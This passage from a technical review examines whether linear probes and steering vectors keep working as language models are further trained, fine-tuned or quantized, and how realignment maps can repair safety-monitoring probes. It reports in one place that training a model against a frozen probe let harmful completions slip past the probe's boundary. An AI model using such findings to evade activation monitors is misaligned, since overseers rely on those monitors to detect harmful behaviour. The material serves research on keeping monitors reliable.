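A classifier that used only word frequencies made the same distinction with an AUC of 0.991, so the probes may have been separating mathematics from trivia, with little need to represent reasoning or recall. The comparison also has only two end points. Nabi used public models and did not carry out the reinforcement learning, so any other difference between the two models would contribute to the measured rotation.

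In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes directly between models, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The concept was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts came from private chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with human and AI versions of similar material.

Laubrock fitted one set of probes to the average activation over the text and another to the activation at the last position in the prompt, where the model was about to answer a question about who had written the text. Laubrock then tested each probe on the other model in the pair. The score was d′, the class separation introduced earlier, calculated from the AUC.

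The test recomputed each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the new model, so it was the more lenient test of the weights alone.

The probes transferred with little loss at the text positions. The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth, and 94% of individual losses were at most 0.10. Some of this stability is a ceiling effect, since most probes on the newspaper and textbook data already had the highest d′ the test could measure. The chat messages were harder, so they give a better test. The largest loss there was 0.16, which lowers the AUC by at most about 0.03.

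At the last position, the loss in d′ grew with depth. In the top third of the layers, it averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 for the authorship data. A probe with a d′ of 2.66, the median for newspaper articles at two-thirds depth, has an AUC of 0.97. A loss of 0.7 would lower the AUC to 0.92, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.70.

Refitted probes could often still read authorship at the last position, although in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one kind of text after post-training. Frozen probes lost much of their ability to read it there. Some still worked, but for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper articles their d′ was near zero.

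Results at the last position were similar for other judgments, including whether a statement was true and whether a hotel review was genuine. The losses averaged 0.5 to 1.1 in the top third of the layers. The exception was OLMo 2, which had no loss in its upper layers for the truth of negated statements.

The results probably differ between positions because post-training changes how a model prepares an answer more than how it processes the text. The last position in these prompts comes right before an answer about authorship, so it would be especially sensitive to such a change. A monitoring probe that reads the last token can use the whole prompt, but its weights may need replacing sooner.

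The stable text probes may have relied on simple word cues. For the chat messages, a classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73, and a probe on the average input embedding, which no layer had processed yet, had a d′ of 1.48. Probes on deeper activations at the last position had a median d′ of 1.35. If post-training leaves the word cues intact, a probe that uses them can transfer even when the model's more complex representations change.

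Changing the texts hurt the probe's performance much more than changing the model. When Laubrock applied a probe fitted to newspaper articles to chat messages on the same Gemma 3 models, the median d′ at the text positions was −0.48, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.37. The probe tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Good transfer between checkpoints on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a general direction for AI authorship.

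### Frozen networks that predict success

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to reuse a probe on later checkpoints so that developers could follow a model's performance during training without spending time generating and marking answers. They trained small networks to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Evaluating OLMo 3 7B this way took about 3 minutes instead of an hour.

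To get labels during pretraining, they sampled eight answers to each question and calculated the share that were correct. Their best reader was a small transformer that took activations from the main model's layers as input. At step 800,000 of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, it had an average AUC of 0.79 across six sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe.

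Liu and colleagues report that networks trained at earlier checkpoints generalised reasonably well to later ones. This is encouraging for their purpose but weak evidence that a concept keeps a fixed direction. The networks are nonlinear and combine several layers, so they have no single weight vector to compare with a linear probe's. The poor linear result also suggests that the information was not available in linear form.

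The labels in this experiment can also change during training, unlike those in the other experiments. The model may fail a question at one checkpoint and be able to answer it at the next, whereas a true statement stays true. A frozen probe can predict success accurately only if its output changes along with the labels.

The frozen reader could still get many predictions right by learning which questions are difficult. Hard questions tend to remain harder than easy ones, so what it learned about difficulty would transfer even if it detected nothing about the model's progress. Testing it only on questions whose success rate changed substantially between the two checkpoints would help show whether it detects progress or only difficulty.

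## What has changed when a frozen probe fails

A frozen probe can fail on a later checkpoint for several reasons. Sometimes a new threshold is enough to fix the probe, but other failures require new weights. If the concept has become harder to read, even new weights will not restore the old score.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose further training changes every activation at one layer in the same way, so that an input's activation goes from h at the old checkpoint to h′ at the new one. In the table, a is a fixed vector, s is a positive number, R is a rotation or reflection, and M is any other invertible matrix. Multiplying by M is called a non-orthogonal change. It can stretch the space more in some directions than in others, which changes the angles between vectors.

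| Change | Frozen probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC | Repair for the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: h′ = h + a | unchanged | unchanged | new threshold |
| Uniform rescaling: h′ = sh | unchanged | unchanged | new threshold |
| Rotation: h′ = Rh | usually falls | unchanged | rotate the activations back |
| Non-orthogonal change: h′ = Mh | usually falls | unchanged | apply the inverse of M |
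| Loss: added noise, or a matrix that flattens the concept's direction | usually falls | falls | none |

The entries for refitted probes assume plenty of labelled data and a light penalty on the weights. Real training can also move different inputs in different ways, in which case no single matrix describes the change exactly.

Uniformly rescaling the activations can make a frozen probe less accurate even though its AUC stays the same. Suppose harmful requests score 4 on average, harmless ones score 0 on average, and the threshold is 2. If every activation shrinks by half, the averages become 2 and 0, and the probe misses half of the harmful requests.

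Such score changes probably explain the threshold failures in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. The paper repeated its test with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. In each of nine test cases, the network's AUC changed by at most 0.0079, and a new threshold brought its false-positive rate to between half and twice the target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that, in a model fine-tuned against a frozen probe, harmful completions crossed the probe's fixed boundary but stayed separable from harmless ones.

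### Drift that leaves behaviour intact

A frozen probe can fail even if the model behaves exactly as before. Braun and colleagues showed this for linear networks, in which the second layer's weights can undo any invertible transformation of the first layer's output. For example, take a network that copies two inputs into a hidden activation h = (x₁, x₂) and outputs h₁ + 2h₂. A second network with the same output can be built from this matrix and its inverse, written with a semicolon between rows:

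Q = [0 1; 1 1] and Q⁻¹ = [−1 1; 1 0].

The first layer now applies Q, so the hidden activation becomes h′ = (x₂, x₁ + x₂). The output weights change from (1, 2) to (1, 2)Q⁻¹ = (1, 1). The output is therefore x₂ + (x₁ + x₂), which is still x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (3, −1), the hidden activation changes from (3, −1) to (−1, 2), but both networks output 1.

Suppose that x₁ averages 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, while x₂ averages zero for both. Each has independent noise of variance one. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads x₁ from the first network and is 97.7% accurate. On the second network the same probe reads x₂, so it performs at chance. The weights (−1, 1) recover x₁ exactly, because −x₂ + (x₁ + x₂) = x₁.

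Braun and colleagues also studied networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Fewer changes to these networks leave their outputs exactly the same, but hidden units can still swap places, and a unit's incoming weights can grow if its outgoing weights shrink to match. Many more changes are possible if the network only has to keep its predicted classes. Braun and colleagues rearranged one network's hidden activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants without changing its predictions on the training set.

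Ordinary training of a transformer is unlikely to make such a change exactly, but activations can change a lot while performance on a particular task stays level. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested OLMo 1B on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of pretraining, but its middle-layer activations for these sentences kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. The model was presumably still learning other things, so this does not show that its overall function stayed fixed.

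### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If the old and new activations differ by a matrix and a shift, researchers can estimate both without any concept labels. This procedure, realignment, has four steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both checkpoints, and store each text's old activation hᵢ and new activation hᵢ′ from the same layer and token position.
2. Fit a map that predicts the old activations from the new ones.
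3. Pass new activations through the map and apply the old probe to the result.
4. Test the probe on labelled examples that played no part in fitting the map.

The least-squares version of step 2 finds the matrix A and vector a that minimise

Σ ‖Ahᵢ′ + a − hᵢ‖².

An affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a shift, can undo every change in the table except loss. To predict one old coordinate, the map needs a weight for each new coordinate and an offset, which makes 4,097 unknowns at a width of 4,096. Fitting it therefore requires considerably more than 4,097 texts or a penalty on the matrix A.

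The orthogonal version, called the Procrustes method, allows only a rotation or reflection. It subtracts each checkpoint's mean activation, then sums the products hᵢhᵢ′ᵀ to get a matrix C. The singular value decomposition of C is USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. The best orthogonal map is UVᵀ.

In the two-input example, the least-squares map is exactly Q⁻¹, and it brings the old probe's accuracy back up from 50% to 97.7%. The Procrustes map brings it back up to only 93.8%, because Q also stretches the space and no rotation or reflection can undo the stretching.

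Dingeto tried realignment on the small transformers whose readers had fallen to near chance within 1,500 training steps. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the readers' performance in all nine cases. However, six of these appear to be cross-seed cases, in which the reader moved between models trained from different random starting points. Only three seem to involve a later checkpoint of the same model.

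Dingeto also compared different types of map on three pairs of models, two of which paired models trained from different random seeds. Rotation alone recovered about half of what the readers had lost. Recovering nearly all of it required a non-orthogonal map of rank 16 to 64, which acts through 16 to 64 independent directions out of 256. Maps of rank 1 and 4 recovered almost nothing.

Only one of these three pairs shows what happened during continued training, so the proportions are uncertain. The required rank may also depend on the task. One of Dingeto's two scenarios uses stories with 20 names, 12 places and 12 objects, and a reader needs many directions to tell them apart. A probe for a single yes-or-no concept uses only one direction, so a simpler map might be enough.

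The rotation result suggests a limit to one theoretical account of drift. Braun and colleagues show that noise in the weights of a linear network favours solutions whose hidden activations differ only by a rotation or reflection. If drift always stayed among such solutions, the Procrustes map would have fully restored the frozen probes' performance.

### Frozen probes after fine-tuning and quantization

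*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests frozen probes and realignment on two larger, instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its probes, which it calls monitors, cover four concepts:

- Harmfulness: whether a request is harmful.
- Privacy: whether a text contains personal information.
- Refusal-compliance: whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.
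- High stakes: whether a synthetic prompt describes a high-stakes situation.

The probes read the last prompt token at six layers. For each layer and concept, the experiment fits five probes to different samples of the training data, then freezes them and updates the model in up to twelve ways. Five updates are forms of quantization, three of them available only for Qwen. Three are LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information. Three more merge those adapters into the model's weights. The last is QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

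This gives 21 updated models and 2,520 cells, where a cell is one combination of model, update, concept, layer and probe. Every frozen probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. The study counts a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
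| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Big drops are much more common with fine-tuning than with quantization. At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, they occur in more than 35% of the cells in every fine-tuning group and fewer than 7% of the quantization cells.

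The number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence, because merged and unmerged adapters caused nearly the same failures, with 98% overlap between their sets of big drops. Counting each pair once leaves only eight distinct fine-tuning updates, four for each model. Training the refusal adapter with three different seeds gave similar losses, which makes it less likely that a single unusual run explains the result.

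Quantization seems to do little harm because it keeps each weight close to its old value, which keeps the activations at every layer close too. Fine-tuning does not limit weight changes in this way. The paper instead suggests this is because quantization aims to preserve the model's function, but the two-matrix example shows that activations can change even when the function does not.

The losses also varied between concepts. Big drops occurred in 57% of the cells for privacy, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantized models, but quantization caused only 16 of the benchmark's 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells must therefore have had a big drop. The privacy rate may be so high partly because two of the fine-tuning conditions directly trained the models to rewrite text containing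 personal information.

In a separate check on 42 cells, new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so the concepts had mostly stayed decodable. In another check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. This is consistent with Laubrock's finding that frozen probes lose more at the position where the model is about to answer.

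The study also tried to predict which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. Predictions based only on the concept, layer, model and type of update had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual losses. Adding measurements of the original probes and activations raised the correlation only to 0.703. Those four factors were therefore more informative than the geometry of the original activations, at least with the measurements the study chose.

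### Repairing the frozen probes

The realignment test used a separate grid of 216 cells covering three updates. It fitted one map for each model, update and layer, using unlabelled prompts that did not appear in the test. In 105 cells, the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in the other 111, so none needed new labels.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The actual scores were well above this lenient standard. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC, and the best maps returned them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

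The study's first control replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, and its second paired each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt before fitting the map. Both controls made the probes perform much worse than leaving them unchanged, so the repairs depended on matching the two models' activations for the same texts.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used this design in a smaller test, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. Frozen probes for unsafe XSTest prompts lost an average of 0.048 to 0.098 AUC across six layers. The benchmark's probes for the same kind of prompt were its most stable, so a probe's stability in one fine-tuning run may not carry over to another.

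Bakker and Louizos also tried a different input for the probe. They chose a set of reference prompts, called anchors, and described each new prompt by the angles between its activation and the anchors' activations. Their best version joined the activations from all six layers before measuring the angles. With this version, frozen probes lost at most 0.012 in AUC on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model.

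If an update only rotates or uniformly rescales the activations, the angles between prompts stay the same, provided that the updated model also processes the anchors. Frozen probes that read these angles should then lose no AUC. But when Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors on the updated models, probes that used a single layer still lost 0.026 to 0.076 in AUC on average. Rotation and uniform rescaling can't explain this loss, so it must come from a shift, another non-orthogonal change or a concept that had become harder to read.

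### When a map cannot help

In Dingeto's experiment, removing the heads from Pythia-160M lowered the AUC of refitted probes from 0.98 to 0.79, and realignment cannot restore that lost readability. The decline was clearer on a harder task, in which the probe had to identify which of 64 words appeared eight positions earlier. Accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, close to the 14% for a model that had never had the heads.

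Words that the heads had never covered stayed at an AUC of about 0.80 throughout, so the loss was specific to the words that the heads had made unusually readable.

Dingeto produced a more complete loss in the small transformers by training them to bring their activations closer to another network's reconstructions of those activations. At every strength tested, this removed story details that probes had been able to read, and refitted probes also lost accuracy. The models still predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, although some of it may have survived in a nonlinear form that a linear probe could not read.

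A model's behaviour can therefore stay stable after either a harmless change of coordinates or the loss of a concept. A refitted probe can tell the two apart if it has enough labelled data.

A concept can become less readable and the direction that reads it can change in the same training run. In the reinforcement-learning experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting the probe recovered only about half of the accuracy the frozen probe had lost. The experimenters could help explain the gap between the frozen and refitted probes by realigning the frozen probe in stages, first adjusting its offsets, then trying a rotation, and finally an affine map. The improvement at each stage would indicate how much of the gap that kind of change accounts for. But if the refitted probe is close to the best possible linear probe, no affine map will raise accuracy much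 above the refitted probe's score.

### Whether repair shows that the direction survived

Realignment leaves the old weights w unchanged, which may suggest that the old direction still works. But the repaired probe's score is

w·(Ah′ + a) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·a + b).

So the vector that reads the new activations is Aᵀw, which can point in a very different direction from w. In the two-input example, w is (1, 0) and Aᵀw is (−1, 1), and the angle between them is 135 degrees.

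In that example the repair fully restores accuracy, to 97.7%. The best single vector for both networks, roughly (1, 1.62), scores 85.3% on each. If the standard is 90% accuracy, the concept is decodable in both networks, but direction identity fails because no single vector meets the standard in both.

A least-squares repair in effect fits a new probe, using the old probe's scores on unlabelled texts as labels. The map predicts every old coordinate from the new activations, and the old probe takes a weighted sum of those predictions. A linear regression that predicts the old probe's scores directly from the new activations gives exactly the same result.

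A successful repair is good evidence that the concept is still decodable, because the repaired probe is a linear probe on the new model. It also shows that the two checkpoints correspond, since what the old probe would have scored can be predicted from the new activations. A successful rotation would show a closer correspondence, because a single rigid map would have to work for every concept.

Neither kind of correspondence requires the two models to share a direction. Six of Dingeto's nine successful repairs appear to involve models with different random seeds, whose coordinates would not be expected to match. Bakker and Louizos found something similar with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained separately but have the same width and number of layers. On trivia questions, ordinary probes performed at chance when moved from one model to the other, but probes that used angles to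 anchors transferred well.

A correspondence can also be hard to find when both models represent the concept. Bakker and Louizos trained anchor-based probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Probes trained on other models had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, but a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. This method failed to transfer the probes even though the concept was decodable in each model, but a map fitted to paired activations might have done better.

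Crosscoders use the same weaker notion of a shared concept. A crosscoder is a version of the sparse autoencoder that represents several checkpoints with one common set of features. For an input with activation h_c at checkpoint c, it computes the features f and then reconstructs each activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c h_c + e), ĥ_c = D_c f + d_c.

The sum is over the checkpoints, and a penalty pushes most features to zero on any one input. Each feature has a single value for a given input but a separate vector for each checkpoint, which is its column in D_c.

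Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. One Pythia triplet covers checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The crosscoders let them follow a feature through training even if the model comes to represent it in a different direction.

The relative decoder norm is a common measure of whether two checkpoints share a feature. It divides the length of the feature's vector at one checkpoint by the sum of its lengths at both, so a value near 0.5 means the feature is about equally strong in each. The measure ignores the angle between the two vectors, so a feature can score exactly 0.5 even if they are perpendicular. To find out whether the feature has kept its direction, researchers would have to measure that angle or use one checkpoint's vector as a frozen probe on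 the other.

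## Whether the same direction keeps the same effect on behaviour

A frozen probe can keep reading a concept after the probe's direction has stopped affecting the model's output. The transfer tests described so far measure only what a vector detects in the activations. To test a vector's effect on behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding the vector to the activations and seeing how the output changes. The same vector may change the output at one checkpoint but not at another.

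Suppose each activation has two coordinates, which both average 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, with independent noise of variance one. At the first checkpoint, the later layers refuse a request if the first coordinate is above zero, and by the second checkpoint they use the second coordinate instead. The activations haven't changed, so a frozen probe with weights (1, 0) is 97.7% accurate at both checkpoints. The model also makes the right decision 97.7% of the time at both. But adding (3, 0) to the average harmless activation, (−2, −2), makes the model refuse at the first checkpoint and has no effect at the second.

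Adding a small vector αv to an activation changes an output score by approximately α g·v, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. The gradient depends on the later layers, while a probe's accuracy depends on how the activations are distributed, so training can change either one without changing the other.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), the experimenters used a base model's activations to compute a vector for backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned reasoning model reliably made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. Both models represent the direction, so fine-tuning probably gave it a new role.

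### Controls for a steering test

In a steering test, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv at one or more layers and lets the rest of the model run as usual. A large enough push in any direction will change the output, so the test needs random vectors of equal length for comparison. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) subtracted the base model's average activation from that of the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B and added the difference to the base model. The rate at which the base model followed a biasing cue in the prompt rose from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer. A random vector of about the same length left the rate at 0.17 or 0.18.

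Outperforming a random vector is a fairly weak test. At a width of 4,096, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient g would have about six times the effect of a typical random vector, even though it is 84 degrees away from the most effective direction.

Steering can also damage correct answers, so counting only repaired errors is misleading. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports both repairs and damage. At a strength of 25, steering helped on 11.7% of items and hurt on 1.5%, while a matched random vector helped on 1.5% and hurt on 2.9%. A strength of 30 recovered 40% of the improvement from DPO training but failed the study's check for side effects. The largest strength that passed, 20, recovered 35%.

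Comparisons between checkpoints also need a fair choice of steering strength, because the same strength may disturb one checkpoint more than another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares different directions in one model by adjusting the strength of each until they all change next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Researchers could do the same across checkpoints, although strengths matched on neutral text may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task.

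According to the same study, a good probe can make a poor steering vector because its weights need not point along the difference between the class means. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the weights were (1, −0.8), but the classes differed only on the first coordinate. Steering along these weights also changes the second coordinate, which the probe uses only to cancel noise. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later activations. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

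A null result may come from the steering method. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding probe weights at one layer did not change behaviour, and probes at later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers did affect the output. But a more elaborate method doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to improve a model's answers, including trained adapters, and none consistently changed the model's success rate on held-out questions.

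### When a readable direction starts to have an effect

A complete experiment would take a vector from every checkpoint and add it to the model at every checkpoint, as in the transfer matrix for probes. The two pretraining studies below compute a new vector at each checkpoint and add it only to the model at that checkpoint, so they fill in only the diagonal of the matrix.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, from 160M to 12B parameters, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. For each model, checkpoint and family of tasks, Xun fitted a logistic-regression probe and then took three measurements:

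- The probe's AUC measures whether the target is readable from the activations.
- The AUC of the model's answer score measures whether the output distinguishes right answers. The score is the output value for the designated answer token minus the highest value for any other token.
- The steering effect is the average change in the answer score when Xun adds the probe direction, scaled to length one, at the layer the probe reads.

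Xun reports the steering effect as a z-score, which is the effect's distance from the average effect of random vectors of the same length, divided by the standard deviation of those random effects. Each probe was fitted at its own checkpoint, so the study does not follow one vector through training. Xun calls the probes frozen, meaning only that each stayed fixed after it was fitted, but this report calls them refitted.

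The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 on development data at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The outputs improved much more slowly, and steering rarely had a clear effect. The table gives the results for the 12B model.

| Training step | AUC of the model's answer score | Steering effect (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
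| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Across all six sizes, the z-score was between −2 and 2 in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The only clearly positive result was for the 12B model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so a single positive one is weak evidence of an effect. The other four results were negative, meaning that the push lowered the answer score. These are harder to attribute to chance because they all occurred in the first 2,000 steps.

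In most of these models, probes could read the target by step 1,000, but steering still had no clear effect at step 143,000, so the full lag between reading and effect could not be measured. Xun also analysed which measurement changed first, and it was readability in all 11 included cases. However, cases were included only if they reached their milestones in a standard order, so this agreement is weak evidence. The study found no clear relationship between model size and how quickly the other measurements caught up, but the interval is wide enough to allow a trend in either direction.

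Word cues might explain part of the lag, because a probe that detects the wording of a prompt may have little connection to the model's answer. The earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so there is no untrained model for comparison.

The pushes were also weak, and none of length one changed the average answer score by more than 0.016. If the output responds in proportion to the push, a longer push would not change the z-score, because the effects of random pushes would grow at the same rate. But a model may not respond proportionally to a large push. Xun found no effect at other strengths either, but does not list them. A smaller replication on two OLMo 2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

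Xun also found that a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B files contains identical weights under different checkpoint labels, and used a correct copy instead. With the faulty files, a frozen probe would appear to transfer perfectly between those checkpoints.

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steering started working only late in pretraining. They took checkpoints of the 7B Crystal model every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. For each of six emotions, they compared activations for pairs of contrasting prompts and extracted the main direction of variation in the differences. They then added this direction at ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output.

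Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Steering towards fear also worked relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results. The model could express anger when prompted before steering could produce it, so an inability to write angry text does not fully explain the delay.

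The timing may still be explained either by early vectors that were too noisy, as She and colleagues suggest, or by early models that would not have responded even to a good vector. Adding a late vector to an early checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations. Success would show that the early model could already respond, but failure could mean either that it couldn't or that it represented anger in a different direction.

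A readable direction may also have little effect because later layers use only part of an activation. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split activations into components and looked for small weighted subsets that preserved a chosen property, at eight checkpoints in each of seven models. They needed about 83% of the available components to preserve what a fitted linear map could pass to the output layer, but only about 7% to preserve the model's actual predictions, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Those shares depend on the penalty for keeping components, which was the same in both cases.

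### Repairing binding errors

Steering had much larger effects in the binding experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, where the model must recall which task goes with a name. When the probe and the model gave different answers, the experimenters pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the activation's length. They also tested pushes towards the true answer and random pushes of the same length. The table shows how many errors each kind of push corrected.

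| Model | Step | Errors | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
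| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

In the 1.4B model, pushes towards the probe's answer repaired 19% of errors at step 8,000 and 64% at step 143,000. This rise may have occurred because the probe's answers became more accurate, rather than because its direction gained influence over the output. Pushes towards the true answer already repaired 80% of errors at step 8,000, and the two kinds of push are identical when the probe's answer is correct.

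A rough calculation suggests that better choices by the probe could explain most of the increase. It assumes that a push towards a wrong answer never repairs an error, and that a push towards the true answer works equally well whether or not the probe would have chosen it. Under these assumptions, the probe chose correctly on 19/80, or about 23%, of the errors at step 8,000 and on 64/89, or about 72%, at the end. In another set of the study's trials, probes were right on 74 of 321 errors (23%) at step 8,000 and on 225 of 272 (83%) at step 143,000. The comparison is only rough because the study's files don't record the probe's choice on each steered trial, and the two sets may use different layers.

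The earlier rise from 3% to 80% needs a different explanation, because the experimenters supplied the true answer at both checkpoints. They also refitted the probe and could select a different layer each time, so the vectors may have improved, or the model may have become more responsive to them. In the 6.9B model, repairs towards the true answer kept rising after step 8,000, so better choices by the probe probably don't fully explain the results there.

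The damage steering did to correct answers also changed during training. At step 8,000, steering the 1.4B model towards the probe's answer lowered its accuracy on all 400 trials from 25.5% to 23.8%, even though it corrected 56 wrong answers. If the accuracy and correction figures come from the same run, as the matching error counts suggest, steering also spoiled about 60 of the 102 answers that were originally correct. At step 143,000, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and spoiled only a few correct answers.

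These results limit how far the lag in Xun's experiment generalises. In the binding study, steering towards the true answer worked well by step 8,000. Both studies used Pythia models, but the binding study used a different task and much longer pushes.

### Using earlier vectors in a finished model

Other experiments keep the model fixed and vary the checkpoint that the vector comes from. In an early example, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computed a mean-difference vector for truthfulness at a checkpoint halfway through the pretraining of the 7B Amber model and added it to AmberChat, the fine-tuned version. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, this raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.68. A vector from AmberChat itself raised it to 0.66. Both vectors slightly reduced general ability,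 lowering scores on the MMLU knowledge test from 0.37 to 0.34.

Maruyama and Pace steered the final OLMo 3 7B Instruct model with harmfulness directions from six checkpoints. They tested strengths from −2 to 2 and had a language model classify each response as a refusal, an answer or incoherent text. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made the output incoherent, and scaling them relative to the size of the activations did not give reliable control over refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards had modest effects of the expected sign. Directions from post-trained checkpoints had much stronger effects, and even small positive pushes could greatly increase refusals. Negative pushes had only a modest effect, which suggests that harmfulness is just one of the things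 that lead the model to refuse. The post reports no random-vector control, so some of the refusals may be a response to any disturbance of the activations.

They also measured how well fixed directions read harmfulness at other checkpoints. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards had high AUCs on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models, so the late-pretraining directions read harmfulness well even in the models they steered only modestly. The direction from initialisation also eventually reached a high AUC on later checkpoints. However, this test used the original prompts, where word cues can produce high scores, and AUCs near 1 can hide differences between directions. The test therefore shows that a direction can read harmfulness well without steering strongly, but not exactly how much more its steering weakened than its reading.

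*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered models towards traits such as sycophancy and used a language-model judge to measure the change. In both OLMo 3 and Apertus-8B, vectors from early pretraining generally still steered the Instruct version. The exception in Apertus was the vector for evil, which had almost no effect on the Instruct model if it came from before 13 trillion tokens of training. How early a useful vector appears therefore seems to depend on the concept.

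### What steering cannot show about the unmodified model

Steering can show whether later layers still respond to a direction, which a probe's score at the steered layer cannot. But steering does not show that the model relies on that direction in normal use. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by only 0.1 along a direction, and a push of 5 along it makes the model refuse. The push is 50 times the natural difference, so the model may respond to it even if the natural difference has almost no influence on refusals. A push no larger than 0.1 would be a more relevant test.

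Steering that reproduces the effect of training may still work differently from training. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) steered a base model along one direction and reproduced most of the accuracy gained in post-training. But for each point of accuracy, steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning markers in the text as post-training did. The paper therefore also steered the post-trained models against this direction to test whether their gains depended on it.

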